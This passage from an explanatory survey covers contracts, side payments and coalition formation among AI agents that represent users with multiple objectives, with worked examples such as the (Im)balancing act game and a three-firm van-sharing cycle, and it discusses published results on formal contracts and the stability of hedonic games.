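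The same method can stabilise any joint behaviour if the fine exceeds the most an agent could gain by leaving and somebody can detect the breach and collect the money. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) lists reputation, legal contracts, smart contracts and program games as ways to enforce a commitment. A smart contract is a program, usually on a blockchain, that makes transfers automatically once certain conditions hold. In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the others, so it can be written to cooperate only with programs that will cooperate in return.

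### Paying for an unbalanced result

Payments also allow bargains that the users would otherwise reject. Suppose they can pay each other in a common unit, so that a payment of one point lowers the payer's utility by one and raises the recipient's by one. Their total utility is

u₁ + u₂ = 12 + d²,

where d is again the distance from balance. The total peaks at 16 when both agents play L or both play R. At (L, L), user 1 has all 16 points and user 2 has none, so user 2 would need compensation. The fallback of 8 and 3 from the previous section adds up to 11, which leaves a surplus of 5. An equal split gives the users 10.5 and 5.5 and requires a payment of 5.5 from user 1 to user 2. Both do better than under the bargain without payments.

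Suppose user 1 owes the 5.5 only if agent 2 plays L in every round. Agent 2 can get at most 4 by doing anything else, so it complies. Agent 1 also plays L, which is its best reply to L even without a contract. (L, L) is therefore the only equilibrium. Any payment between 4 and 8 would work. Below 4, agent 2 would rather restore balance, and above 8, user 1 would be better off with the fallback.

The condition attached to the payment matters as much as its size:

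| | User 1 | User 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2 always plays L and user 1 pays** | 10.5 | 5.5 | 16 |
| **User 1 pays regardless, so agent 2 always plays R** | 2.5 | 9.5 | 12 |
| **User 1 pays pro rata, so agent 2 plays R 31% of the time** | 8 | 5.89 | 13.89 |
| **Agent 2 always plays L but user 1 doesn't pay** | 16 | 0 | 16 |

Paying pro rata may look fair, but it fails because user 2 judges averages. Suppose user 1 pays 5.5 times the share of rounds in which agent 2 plays L. If agent 2 plays R in a share r of the rounds, the average result is (4 − 2r, 2r) and user 2 gets

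(4 − 2r) × 2r + 5.5 × (1 − r) = 5.5 + 2.5r − 4r².

This is largest at r ≈ 0.31, where user 2 has about 5.89. User 1 is back at 8, so agent 2's gain of 0.39 removes user 1's entire benefit from the contract.

Agent 2 gains by complying slightly less than fully because user 2 values a little balance highly when the result is otherwise completely one-sided. Choosing R in 1% of rounds, rather than none, adds about 0.08 to user 2's utility and loses only 0.055 in payment. If user 2 judged each round separately, L would be worth 5.5 in every round and R only 4, so agent 2 would comply.

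An all-or-nothing payment solves this, but one accidental R then costs user 2 the full 5.5. A steeper rate is more forgiving. If user 2 loses 8r instead of 5.5r, its total becomes 5.5 − 4r², which is highest when agent 2 never plays R. One slip in 100 rounds then costs user 2 almost nothing. (For M, the original rate is already a sufficient deterrent.)

The contract must bind user 1 as well. Agent 1 has no incentive to leave (L, L), but user 1 would have 16 instead of 10.5 by keeping the 5.5 payment. If agent 2 expects this, it won't play L. User 1 could solve this by depositing the 5.5 beforehand with a third party or in a smart contract.

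Users who expect to deal with each other for a long time may manage without an outside enforcer. Suppose they judge each month's average and settle up at the end of the month, and agent 2 permanently goes back to forcing balance if user 1 misses a payment. By not paying, user 1 saves 5.5 once but loses 2.5 in every later month. If user 1 values each month at δ times the one before, user 1 does at least as well by keeping the agreement when 2.5δ / (1 − δ) is at least 5.5, which requires a δ of about 0.69 or more. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes agreements of this type as *relational contracts*, which the parties enforce through social sanctions or by ending a valuable relationship.

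All of these figures depend on the common unit. If one point for user 2 is worth w points for user 1, the total in user 1's points is 8 + 4w + (2 − w)d². This total is highest at an extreme when w is below 2 and at balance when w is above 2. With w = 3, user 1's gain from (4, 0) would be too small to compensate user 2, and the best contract would keep the result balanced.

In practice, the unit would usually be money. Using money may also help with the problem, from the previous section, that users who judge averages reveal only how they rank them. If a designer asks a user how much money would make up for getting (4, 0) instead of (2, 2), the answer shows how much more the user values (2, 2). But this works only if an extra unit of money is worth about the same to the user whatever else they have.

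### Formal contracts between learning agents

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), by Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, adds contracts to games that agents learn by trial and error. (The conference version's main title is *Get It in Writing*.) A contract is a rule that assigns each agent i a transfer θᵢ(s, a) for every state s and joint action a. The transfers always sum to zero, so they move reward between agents without changing the total. Under the contract, agent i receives Rᵢ(s, a) + θᵢ(s, a) instead of Rᵢ(s, a).

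Before play begins, one agent proposes a contract and the others accept or reject it. If everyone accepts, the contract's transfers are binding for the whole game. If anyone rejects it, the agents play the original game.

The main theorem concerns *subgame-perfect equilibria*, in which the agents' strategies form an equilibrium from every point the game could reach. This rules out empty threats, such as a threat to refuse a contract that the agent would in fact prefer to sign. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the agents can observe the full state and choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the highest possible total reward. With two agents, the argument runs roughly as follows:

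1. If the responder refuses, it expects some return v from the original game. It therefore accepts any contract worth more than v and refuses any worth less.
2. The proposer can choose the joint behaviour with the highest total reward, W, and set fines so large that each agent does best by following it, as in the prisoner's dilemma above.
3. The proposer can then set the transfers so that the responder gets barely more than v, and keep almost all of W − v for itself.
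4. If an equilibrium had a total below W, the proposer would be getting less than W − v and could gain by switching to such a contract. No equilibrium can therefore have a total below W.

The responder gets v, the same as it would have had without a contract. In the (Im)balancing act, suppose the fallback is 8 and 3. If agent 1 proposes the contract, the users get 13 and 3, and a fine deters agent 2 from restoring balance. If agent 2 proposes, they get 8 and 8. Choosing the proposer by coin toss gives them 10.5 and 5.5 on average, the same as the equal split. Letting several agents make proposals isn't a safe alternative, because Christoffersen and colleagues show by example that the theorem can then fail.

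The theorem doesn't guarantee that agents will learn to use contracts. Early in training, they play badly under any contract, so they may refuse to sign one and never find out how well it could work. The researchers address this with a two-phase training method called Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA). In the first phase, the agents play under randomly chosen contracts and learn how to behave under each. In the second, this behaviour stays fixed while they learn which contracts to propose and accept. The method borrows from research on objectives with unknown weights, where an agent prepares for many possible weights before it learns which ones apply.

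Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in three games with a single move: the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and a public goods game in which players decide how much to pay into a shared pot. They also used three games that unfold over many steps:

- *Harvest.* Agents pick apples, which grow back more slowly where few remain. Under a contract, an agent that picks apples in a sparse area pays the others.
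- *Cleanup.* Apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, which earns the cleaner nothing. Under a contract, the other agents pay for the cleaning.
- *Emergency merge.* Several cars and an ambulance approach a point where they have to merge. A contract can make it worthwhile for the cars to let the ambulance go first.

For comparison, they trained selfish agents without contracts, a central controller that maximised the total reward, and agents that could give rewards away but couldn't attach conditions. They also tried contracts without the two-phase method. Contracts generally produced higher total rewards than selfish training, but the paper reports the totals only in graphs, so it's hard to say precisely how much higher. The simulator made every transfer automatically, so the experiments tested whether agents could learn to choose useful contracts, not whether those contracts could be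 enforced.

In the journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) also cover smaller sets of contracts and agents that can't see the full state. They show that in these cases too, a richer set of contracts leads to higher total reward. This is weaker than a guarantee of the best total, but it applies to more realistic cases. The designer has to weigh the higher reward against the difficulty of exploring a larger set.

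Later researchers have studied how to search for good contracts. *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) treats agents' willingness to join as an objective alongside performance, because a contract is useless if agents won't sign it. Each test of a contract requires training the agents again, so the method tests the contracts predicted to reveal most about the best available trade-offs.

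### Applying the theorem to users who judge averages

Christoffersen and colleagues assume that each agent receives a single number as its reward at every step, and that these rewards add up over time and can be transferred between agents. Rădulescu and colleagues showed that when users average their utilities, their game reduces to an ordinary one, so it meets these assumptions if the utilities share a common unit. In the (Im)balancing act, the reduced game has an equilibrium that gives the users 10 and 3, a total of 13, while the best possible total is 16. By the theorem, contracts would move the agents to (L, L) or (R, R), and the proposer's user would keep the extra 3 points.

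Users with non-linear utilities over averages don't fit, because a single round has no fixed value to them. If the first round is (4, 0), a second round of (4, 0) keeps the average at (4, 0), which is worth 16 to user 1. If the first round is (0, 4), the same second round brings the average to (2, 2), which is worth 8. No set of round-by-round rewards can add up to both values.

Settling once, at the end, would not fully repair this. Each user's total would be the utility of the average plus any payment received. The fines in step 2 would still work, as the payment of 5.5 did, but step 1 would fail in the (Im)balancing act. This is because subgame perfection requires stable behaviour after a refusal too, and a refusal returns the agents to a game with no equilibrium in fixed strategies. The game with contracts therefore has no subgame-perfect equilibrium, so a theorem about all such equilibria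 gives no information about it.

The agents may still have good reason to sign. Suppose both expect agent 2 to play M if there is no contract. User 1 could then get at most 10 by refusing, compared with 10.5 from the contract, and user 2 could get at most 4, compared with 5.5. Signing is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, but it depends on agent 1 believing that agent 2 would stick to M even though agent 2 would have a reason to abandon it.

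The situation is better if agents can react to past results, because Agent 2 can then force balance, which gives a stable fallback of 8 and 4. This left the users with nothing to bargain over when they couldn't make payments. If they can, moving to (L, L) raises the total from 12 to 16, and splitting the gain equally gives them 10 and 6.

Payments in the objectives themselves would not help user 2 at (L, L), where each user receives (4, 0). User 1 could hand over some of its first objective, but it has none of the second to give, so the product of user 2's objectives would stay at zero.

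If the agents instead produce (3, 1), the users can swap. User 1 gives up its one unit of the second objective for a unit of the first, which leaves user 1 with (4, 0) and user 2 with (2, 2). Each user then has its highest utility in the original game, 16 for user 1 and 4 for user 2. The difference in their preferences helps here, because each wants what the other is willing to give up. But many objectives can't be transferred; a commuter can give someone else money, but not the 20 minutes saved by taking a taxi.

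### Actions that nobody can verify

The contract in the (Im)balancing act assumes that an enforcer can see what each agent did. An enforcer who sees only the average result can't tell who caused a departure from (4, 0). If user 1 owes the money only when the average is exactly (4, 0), agent 1 can avoid the payment by playing M once in 100 rounds. The average becomes (3.99, 0.01), and user 1 still has a utility of about 15.92.

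The users could share their utilities instead. Suppose each keeps 65% of its own utility and gives 35% to the other. Agent 2 then maximises

0.65 × (4 − d²) + 0.35 × (8 + 2d²) = 5.4 + 0.05d²,

so it now wants a lopsided result too. At (L, L), the users get 10.4 and 5.6, close to the equal split, and the enforcer never has to work out who did what. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* measures how much of their own reward agents can keep under such sharing while the group's best outcome remains best for each of them. In the prisoner's dilemma above, they can keep up to two-thirds. The weakness of sharing is that the enforcer must know the users' utilities, and user 1 would gain by claiming to value (4, 0) less than it does.

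Sometimes an enforcer can verify one part of an agent's work but not another. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a result from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about workers with several tasks. If a school pays teachers by their students' test scores, the teachers may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. The school may do better by paying a fixed salary. Similarly, an agent that books travel may choose tight connections if its contract rewards low fares, because the receipt shows the fare but not the risk of missing a train. A weaker reward for low fares could produce a better journey.

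### Terms that nobody wrote

A *complete contract* specifies what each party must do and receive in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such contracts are usually impossible to write, whether for people or for AI systems. The parties can't imagine every situation, and describing even the ones they can imagine takes time and money. Some terms would cost too much to enforce. A party may also leave out a term on purpose, because raising it would reveal something the party wants to keep private. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about language models, which have too many possible outputs for anyone to assign the right reward to each.

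People cope with gaps in contracts partly because courts and customs fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot and a person who are each rewarded for every box they carry across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot may knock it over, because its reward doesn't mention vases. The person walks around it, knowing that an employer could charge for the damage even if the contract doesn't mention vases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI systems will also need access to these outside norms. They don't expect designers to be able to write down every norm, because whether breaking a vase is acceptable can depend on what is in the boxes and who is waiting for them.

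Agents can also deliberately leave gaps in a contract to be filled later. Two commuters who contract to share a taxi could agree to renegotiate if there is a strike, refer the matter to an arbitrator, or give one of them the right to decide. For firms, economists have found that this right should go to the party whose decisions not covered by the contract have the greater effect on joint profit. The right also gives its holder power, so the other party may demand compensation for giving it up.

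Changing preferences create a similar difficulty, because the contract may hold agents to an outcome that is no longer worthwhile. Suppose that after signing, user 2 comes to value balance three times as much, so u₂ = 3 × (4 − d²). Now (2, 2) is worth 8 to user 1 and 12 to user 2, a total of 20, while (L, L) still totals 16. With a prohibitive fine, agent 2 can't leave unless user 1 agrees. The old contract, worth 10.5 and 5.5, becomes the fallback for new talks, and an equal split of the extra 4 points gives the users 12.5 and 7.5. User 1 gains 2 points only because user 2's needs changed, a danger economists call *hold-up*.

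A fixed exit fee works better here. User 2 could cancel the contract by giving up the 5.5 and paying user 1 a fee of 2.5. If agent 2 then kept the result balanced, user 1 would still have 10.5 and user 2 would have 9.5. With the original preferences, leaving would give user 2 only 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, so agent 2 would stay. Nobody has to verify that user 2's preferences have changed, because leaving is worthwhile only if they have. The fee has to be set in advance, though, and the right amount depends on how much user 1 would lose.

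### Pressure to sign and harm to outsiders

An agent's signature shows only that it prefers the contract to what would happen if it refused. A proposer that can make refusal worse can therefore offer less. Without a contract, user 2 can count on 4 points if agent 2 can react to past results, but only 3 if agent 1 can force agent 2 to commit to a fixed strategy first. In the second case, agent 1 can offer a point less. This is consistent with the theorem on formal contracts, which concerns only the total reward, not how the agents divide it.

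Designers can limit the proposer's power by choosing the proposer at random or by building fairness into the proposer's own goal. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) tests the second approach in a simulated social dilemma. A *principal*, the party that offers the contracts, learned to offer the same simple linear contract to agents that differed from one another. This equalised their outcomes without reducing overall performance. The result is encouraging, but it depends on a principal that has fairness built into its goal, since a self-interested one would have no reason to offer such terms.

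People who never sign the contract have even less protection. Suppose two taxi firms keep undercutting each other, and each agrees to pay a fine for lowering its fares. The contract solves the firms' prisoner's dilemma, but Carla, who already struggles to stay within her travel budget, pays more for every ride. The theorem's total reward includes only the agents in the game, so by that measure the contract is an improvement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that economists' proof that voluntary trade is efficient assumes, among other things, that people can also trade over effects on third parties.

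One remedy is for the enforcer to refuse to uphold contracts that harm outsiders, as courts do with price-fixing agreements. Another is to give the passengers an agent of their own, whose consent the firms would need. If the passengers lose more than the firms gain, the firms can't compensate them and still come out ahead, so the firms go back to competing.

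## Coalitions that keep breaking up

A binding contract can hold agents to an outcome, but they must first decide whom to sign it with. If agents keep dropping one prospective partner for a better one, they may never sign a contract.

Rădulescu and colleagues examine this problem with the *multi-criteria coalition formation game*, a model that Igarashi and Roijers proposed in 2017. A game consists of a set of agents, a payoff vector for every possible coalition, and a utility function for each agent's user. All members of a coalition receive the same vector but may value it differently. The model doesn't describe how a coalition produces its vector. The members may have to make a long series of decisions together, but the model assumes that a binding agreement settles them.

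A coalition's vector depends only on who belongs to it, not on how the other agents group themselves. Game theorists call games with this property *hedonic games*. An outcome is a *partition*, which puts every agent into exactly one coalition, possibly a coalition of one. It can be stable in several senses:

- *Core stable.* No group of agents would all be better off forming their own coalition. A group that would be better off *blocks* the partition.
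- *Nash stable.* No agent would be better off moving to another coalition in the partition, or being alone, even if the members of the new coalition object.
- *Individually stable.* No agent would be better off alone or in another coalition that would accept it. A coalition accepts a newcomer if none of its members would be worse off.

Every Nash stable partition is individually stable, because no agent wants to move and so none has to be kept out. Core stability neither implies the other two nor follows from them, as Brandl, Brandt and Strobel (2015) point out in *Fractional Hedonic Games*, although Rădulescu and colleagues list it as the strongest of the three. Suppose one agent gets 1 whether or not it has a partner, while the other gets 1 with a partner and 0 alone. Staying apart is core stable because the first agent gains nothing by joining the second, but it isn't individually stable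 because the second wants to join the first and the first doesn't mind.

### Three agents and five partitions

Suppose three firms each send an agent to find a partner for sharing delivery vans. The firms have two objectives, money saved and speed. The first firm weights them at 0.6 and 0.4, the second at 0.5 each, and the third at 0.4 and 0.6.

| Coalition | Payoff vector | Value to agent 1 | Value to agent 2 | Value to agent 3 |
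|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 and 2** | (16, −14) | 4 | 1 | – |
| **1 and 3** | (3, 3) | 3 | – | 3 |
| **2 and 3** | (2, 2) | – | 2 | 2 |
| **All three** | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Any agent alone** | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Agents 1 and 2 would save a lot of money by working together, but they would deliver slowly. Agent 1 values this partnership at 0.6 × 16 − 0.4 × 14 = 4, and agent 2 values it at 8 − 7 = 1. As a result, agent 1 prefers agent 2 as a partner, agent 2 prefers agent 3, and agent 3 prefers agent 1. None of the agents wants all three to work together.

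There are only five partitions, and in each of them some agent has a reason to move:

| Partition | Values to agents 1, 2 and 3 | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone alone** | 0, 0, 0 | Any two agents pair up |
| **1 and 2 together, 3 alone** | 4, 1, 0 | Agent 2 leaves to join agent 3 |
| **2 and 3 together, 1 alone** | 0, 2, 2 | Agent 3 leaves to join agent 1 |
| **1 and 3 together, 2 alone** | 3, 0, 3 | Agent 1 leaves to join agent 2 |
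| **All three together** | −1, −1, −1 | Any agent leaves to be alone |

In each of the first four rows, one agent wants to join another, and both gain from the move. The new pair therefore blocks the partition, and the same move breaks individual stability. In the last row, a single agent can leave without anyone's permission. No partition is core stable or individually stable, so none is Nash stable either.

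*Core stability in hedonic coalition formation* (Woeginger, 2012), a survey of such games, uses these rankings as its first example of a game without a core stable partition. With several objectives, the firms can have these rankings even if they agree on every coalition's savings and speed and have simple linear preferences.

### Why identical preferences prevent the cycle

If all three firms had agent 2's weights, the pairs would be worth 1, 3 and 2. Agents 1 and 3 would form the best coalition and have no reason to leave it, so agent 2 would stay alone. A stable outcome can be found the same way for any number of agents with identical preferences, by forming the coalition with the highest value, removing its members, and repeating with the agents that remain. The outcome is stable because members of the first coalition can't do better, so they will never join a blocking group. Without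 them, members of the second coalition can't do better either, and so on. Woeginger credits this proof to Farrell and Scotchmer.

In the example of the two agents above, a tie might lead the method to leave the first agent alone, although the second could join without making the first worse off. Caskurlu and Kizilkaya (2022), in *On Hedonic Games with Common Ranking Property*, avoid this by comparing whole partitions. They list the agents' utilities in each partition from highest to lowest and choose the partition with the highest first entry, using later entries in turn to break ties. They prove that this partition is core stable, individually stable and Pareto efficient.

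Their proof also shows why agents with identical preferences can't return to a partition they have left. When a group leaves to form a better coalition, it can hurt only its members' former partners. Each former partner had the same utility as a member who left, and that member now has more. The list therefore rises with every departure, and it can't rise forever because the number of partitions is finite. In the van-sharing example, agent 2 gains only 1 by leaving agent 1, which loses 4. The list falls from (4, 1, 0) to (2, 2, 0), so the agents can later return to the partition they left.

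Even when agents value every coalition they share equally, a Nash stable partition may not exist. Suppose one agent gets 1 alone, another gets 3 alone, and each gets 2 if they are together. Whenever they are apart, the first agent joins the second, and the second then leaves, so neither partition is stable.

A stable outcome can also have a low total payoff. For example, if one agent gets 1.01 alone, all n agents get 1 each by working together, and every other coalition yields 0, the first agent works alone and the others get nothing. The total is 1.01 instead of n. Caskurlu and Kizilkaya prove that the loss can't exceed a factor of n.

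### Why nearly identical preferences may not

According to the survey by Rădulescu and colleagues, Igarashi and Roijers proved that for any ε between 0 and 1, there is a game with two objectives and linear utilities in which no two users' weights differ by more than ε, yet no partition is core stable or individually stable. The survey states this for any number of agents, but the result requires at least three agents, because two can only be together or apart, and one of those partitions is always stable. The van-sharing example extends to larger groups if we add agents whose presence in a coalition gives every member (−1, −1).

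Small differences in weights are enough because the payoffs can be large. Two users' values for the same vector differ by

(difference in their weights on the first objective) × (p₁ − p₂).

For agents 1 and 2, this is 0.1 × 30 = 3. If the weights were 0.501, 0.5 and 0.499, a payoff of (1501, −1499) would still be worth 4 to agent 1 and 1 to agent 2, so the agents would go through the same cycle.

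The theorem lets us choose the payoffs after the weights. But if the payoffs are fixed, bringing the weights closer together eventually helps. With the original payoffs, agent 1 prefers agent 3 once its weight on money falls below 17/30, or about 0.567. Agents 1 and 3 are then each other's first choice, so their partnership is stable.

A designer might also measure the objectives on a fixed scale. Dividing all the payoffs in the second version by 1501 puts them between −1 and 1, but each switch then raises the departing agent's utility by less than 0.001. There is still no stable partition, although the gains may be too small for the agents to keep moving.

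In the two-agent games above, disagreement removed the equilibrium only when some user also had a non-linear utility. Here disagreement is enough on its own, partly because agents can change their actions as a group and partly because an agent can't join half a coalition. Nash's theorem relies on mixing actions. Could the three agents do something similar by sharing their time, with each pair working together in some weeks?

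No timetable would satisfy them. Whichever pair works together, u₁ + 2u₂ + u₃ is 6:

- Agents 1 and 2: 4 + 2 × 1 + 0 = 6
- Agents 1 and 3: 3 + 2 × 0 + 3 = 6
- Agents 2 and 3: 0 + 2 × 2 + 2 = 6

Any timetable that mixes the pairs therefore also gives an average of 6. To keep agents 1 and 3 from pairing up permanently, the timetable would have to give agent 1 at least 3, because agent 3 can average 3 only by always being with agent 1. By the same reasoning, agent 2 must get at least 1 to prevent a permanent pairing with agent 1, and agent 3 must get at least 2 to prevent one with agent 2. Meeting all three minimums would require 3 + 2 × 1 + 2 = 7, which is more than 6, so under every timetable some pair would rather work together all the time.

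### Could the talks go on forever?

Rădulescu and colleagues conclude that if every agent simply pursues its own utility, contract negotiations could go on forever, with agents repeatedly switching coalitions before signing. The cycle above shows how this could happen, but only if agents look just one move ahead, can abandon a tentative partner without penalty and never run out of time.

A deadline ends the talks, but the result depends on which agents were together when the talks began. Suppose the talks last a fixed number of rounds. In each round, the member of the current pair who has a better partner available can switch, and the pair that is together at the end signs a binding contract. That agent does better to wait until the last round, because if it switched earlier, its new partner would still have time to leave it. If agents 1 and 2 start together, nothing changes until the final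 round, when agent 2 switches and signs with agent 3. Agents 1 and 3 would both rather be with each other, but the contract prevents it.

Talks can end even sooner if any pair can sign as soon as it meets. Suppose a random pair meets in each round, delay slightly reduces payoffs, and signatures are final. If the other agents sign at the first opportunity, an agent that waits has an equal chance of ending up with either partner or alone. Ignoring delay, waiting is worth (4 + 3 + 0)/3 ≈ 2.33 to agent 1, which would get 3 by signing with its less preferred partner. The corresponding values are 1 and 1 for agent 2, and about 1.67 and 2 for agent 3. With delay included, each agent does better by signing with either partner than by waiting, so the first pair to meet signs a contract.

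Switching costs can also stop the cycle. Each agent that leaves its partner gains 1, so if leaving costs 1 or more, the first pair to form stays together and the third agent gets nothing. If the utilities are annual and the cost is paid only once, an agent must compare the cost with its total gain over the years the new partnership is likely to last. High costs can also preserve bad arrangements. If all three agents started out together at −1 each, none would gain by paying 1 to leave alone for 0, though agents 1 and 3 would still gain by leaving together.

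Foresight alone gives the agents reasons both to stay in a coalition and to leave it. If the coalitions do their work while the agents keep switching, a full cycle gives the agents the same averages as before, 2.33, 1 and 1.67. Agent 1 would do better to stay with agent 3, and agent 3 would do better to stay with agent 2. But if agent 1 is sure to stay with agent 3, agent 3 will leave agent 2 for agent 1 whenever it can. Agent 2 expects this, so it will stay with agent 1 if they are ever together. Agent 1 then has a reason to leave agent 3, because it can keep agent 2 for good.

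The survey therefore describes a risk of open-ended talks, not a general consequence of self-interest. Deadlines and final signatures can stop the switching even when every agent pursues only its own utility. The underlying conflict remains, because some pair will always prefer to break the contract and start again if it could.

Agents may also need to regroup when their users' preferences change. In *Stability Under Valuation Updates in Coalition Formation*, Frank, Novaković and Romen (2026) study how hard it is to compute a new stable partition that is as close as possible to the old one. They focus on moves by single agents.

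### Finding partners by asking questions

A mediator that helps agents find partners may not know their preferences. In Igarashi and Roijers's model, each coalition's payoff vector is public, but the utility functions are private, and users may be unable to write theirs down. In their method, *local stability search*, agents therefore only have to compare two coalitions at a time. Agents move to coalitions they prefer until no agent has an acceptable move left.

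The method can be run unchanged on games without a stable partition, but it can't find one. In the van-sharing example it would keep following the cycle, so the mediator would have to limit the number of moves or notice when a partition came up again. Rădulescu and colleagues report that, in practice, the search often finds individually stable partitions when utilities are linear. It also needs few comparisons.

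Public payoff vectors can make each answer more informative. When agent 1 says that it prefers (16, −14) to (3, 3), a mediator learns that its weight on money is above 0.567. The mediator can then predict agent 1's answer to any other comparison that has the same result for every weight above 0.567. With non-linear utilities, the mediator learns much less from one answer, and Rădulescu and colleagues say it is unclear how well interactive methods would work. They have the same doubt about agents that are still learning what each coalition can achieve, since the estimated payoffs may change during the search.

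A simple calculation suggests why the search usually succeeds with linear utilities. Suppose three agents can work only in pairs, any pair is better than being alone, and each pair's payoffs on the two objectives are independent draws from the same normal distribution. If the agents ranked their possible partners at random, two of the eight equally likely combinations of rankings would be cycles, so a quarter of the games would have no stable partition. With shared payoff vectors and weights of 1, 0.5 and 0 on the first objective, the share falls to about 13.5%. With the weights from the van-sharing example, it is about 1%. Closer weights make cycles rarer but don't rule them out.

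*Stability in Random Hedonic Games* (2024) raises the same issue for larger games. Many known games without a stable partition look unrealistic and depend on carefully chosen numbers, and researchers found some of them only by computer search. The paper therefore studies what happens with high probability in randomly generated games instead of the worst case. Small changes to the payoffs don't break the three-agent cycle, however, because each agent prefers its favourite partner by a full point.

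Agents may never reach a stable partition even when one exists. Suppose all three firms working together received (1, 1) instead of (−1, −1). That coalition would be individually stable, because an agent that left would get 0. But if the agents started as a pair and a single agent, they would repeat the same cycle and never form the larger coalition, because whenever the agent left out asked to join the pair, at least one member would lose by accepting. *Reaching Individually Stable Coalition Structures* (2022) studies when sequences of moves by single agents end, for several classes of hedonic games.

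Limits on who can talk to whom sometimes help. *Individually Stable Dynamics in Coalition Formation over Graphs* (2024) studies agents on a network where a coalition can form only if its members are connected. An individually stable partition always exists if the network contains no loops. The three firms form a loop, since each can deal directly with the other two. If agents 1 and 3 couldn't deal directly, agents 2 and 3 would be each other's favourite available partner and would stay together. Agent 1 would be left alone, so the network's designer would in effect have chosen who lost out.

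### Stability in other hedonic games

The van-sharing example is also a *stable roommates* problem, in which people rank one another and must share rooms in pairs. Caskurlu and Kizilkaya note that such games may have no core stable outcome.

Similar cycles appear when agents care about who their partners are rather than what the coalition produces. In an *additive* hedonic game, each agent assigns a value to every other agent and adds up the values of its partners. Woeginger describes five people at a round table who value the neighbour on their left at 2, the neighbour on their right at 1 and everyone else at −4. Any group of three or more contains someone who would rather be alone, so people form pairs and at least one person is left over. If exactly one is left over, the neighbour on that person's right has a partner worth 1 and will leave to join the person left over, who is worth 2.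 If two neighbours are both alone, they pair up.

In a *fractional* hedonic game, an agent's utility is the average of its values for all the coalition's members, including itself at zero. Brandl and colleagues suggest political parties as an example: members want colleagues who agree with them, and a growing party may become less united and split. Such games may have no core stable, Nash stable or individually stable partition. If agents distinguish only between friends and non-friends, and all friendships are mutual, a Nash stable partition always exists. A core stable partition still may not exist, although the researchers' counterexample has 40 agents.

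When stability isn't guaranteed, it can be hard to find out whether a particular game has a stable partition. Brandl and colleagues show that this is NP-hard for all three kinds of stability in fractional games. For hedonic games in which each agent lists the coalitions it likes at least as much as being alone, Woeginger presents a hardness proof by Ballester that uses the three-agent cycle as a component. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether some of the triples in a collection cover every item exactly once, which is known to be hard. Each item becomes three agents with circular preferences, and one of the three can escape the cycle only by joining a triple from the collection. A core stable partition therefore exists exactly when such a cover exists.

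Checking whether a proposed partition is stable is easy in those games, because the lists contain every coalition that could block it. In additive games, even this check is hard. Deciding whether a core stable partition exists is thought to be harder still, since it requires finding a partition that no coalition would block. These are worst-case results. A program can quickly check all five partitions of three agents, but ten agents have 115,975.

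Practical limits on coalitions can make even much weaker requirements hard to meet. In *Individual Rationality in Constrained Hedonic Games*, Fioravantes, Gahlawat and colleagues (2026) require only that nobody would rather be alone. This is ordinarily easy to satisfy, because everyone can be alone. But if a host has to seat all the guests at exactly two tables, deciding whether an acceptable seating exists is NP-complete, even when any two guests value each other equally. The three firms would face a similar constraint if a regulator required a single van service, since all of them would then get −1.

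Some restrictions on preferences do guarantee stability. In *Metric Hedonic Games on the Line*, de la Haye, Lenzner and colleagues (2026) study agents whose preferences depend on distances along a line, and find that stable partitions always exist, although their quality varies widely. The firms' weights also lie on a line, at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, but the firms choose partners by what a coalition produces, not by how similar their weights are. Agent 3 prefers agent 1, even though agent 2's weights are closer to its own. If it preferred agent 2, agents 2 and 3 would be each other's first choice and the cycle would end.

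Another assumption behind the cycle is that each agent can belong to only one coalition. Cohen drops this assumption in *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions* and also allows for preferences that are not fully known at the start. If each firm had enough vans to run two partnerships at full strength, all three pairs could operate at once, and no firm would have to leave one partner to work with another.

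## What consent to leave, side payments and subsidies add to coalitions

The three van-sharing firms keep changing partners because an agent that leaves ignores what its partner loses.

| Partnership | Value to each member | Total | Who wants to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 and 2** | 4 and 1 | 5 | Agent 2, for agent 3 |
| **1 and 3** | 3 and 3 | 6 | Agent 1, for agent 2 |
| **2 and 3** | 2 and 2 | 4 | Agent 3, for agent 1 |

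An agent alone gets 0, and all three together get −1 each. An enforcer could let an agent veto its partner's departure, the agents could pay one another to stay, or an outsider could pay them to stay.

### Consent to leave

*The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (Bogomolnaia and Jackson, 2002) studies *contractual individual stability*. A partition meets this condition if no agent can gain by moving to another coalition, or by going off alone, without making a member of its old or new coalition worse off. Individual stability already lets the new partners veto a move, and this condition lets the old partners veto it too. It fits binding contracts, because a party that wants to leave one usually needs the others' consent.

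Some partition always meets the condition. If the agents start from any partition and make permitted moves one at a time, each move raises the mover's utility and lowers nobody else's, since the members of both coalitions have agreed and agents elsewhere are unaffected. The sum of the utilities therefore rises with every move, so the agents can never return to a partition they have left. There are finitely many partitions, so the moves must end, and they can end only at a stable one. The proof works for any utility functions, and they don't need a common scale because no agent's utility falls. Apt and Witzel, in *A Generic Approach to Coalition Formation*, use the same argument for coalitions that merge and split, which must stop if every step leads to a partition that ranks higher in a fixed order.

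In the van-sharing example, any two agents may pair up if all three are alone. If all three are together, any of them may leave, because the two left behind also do better. Once a pair has formed, nothing more can happen. If agents 1 and 2 are paired, agent 2 can't leave because agent 1 would drop from 4 to 0. The other two possible pairs are stable for the same reason.

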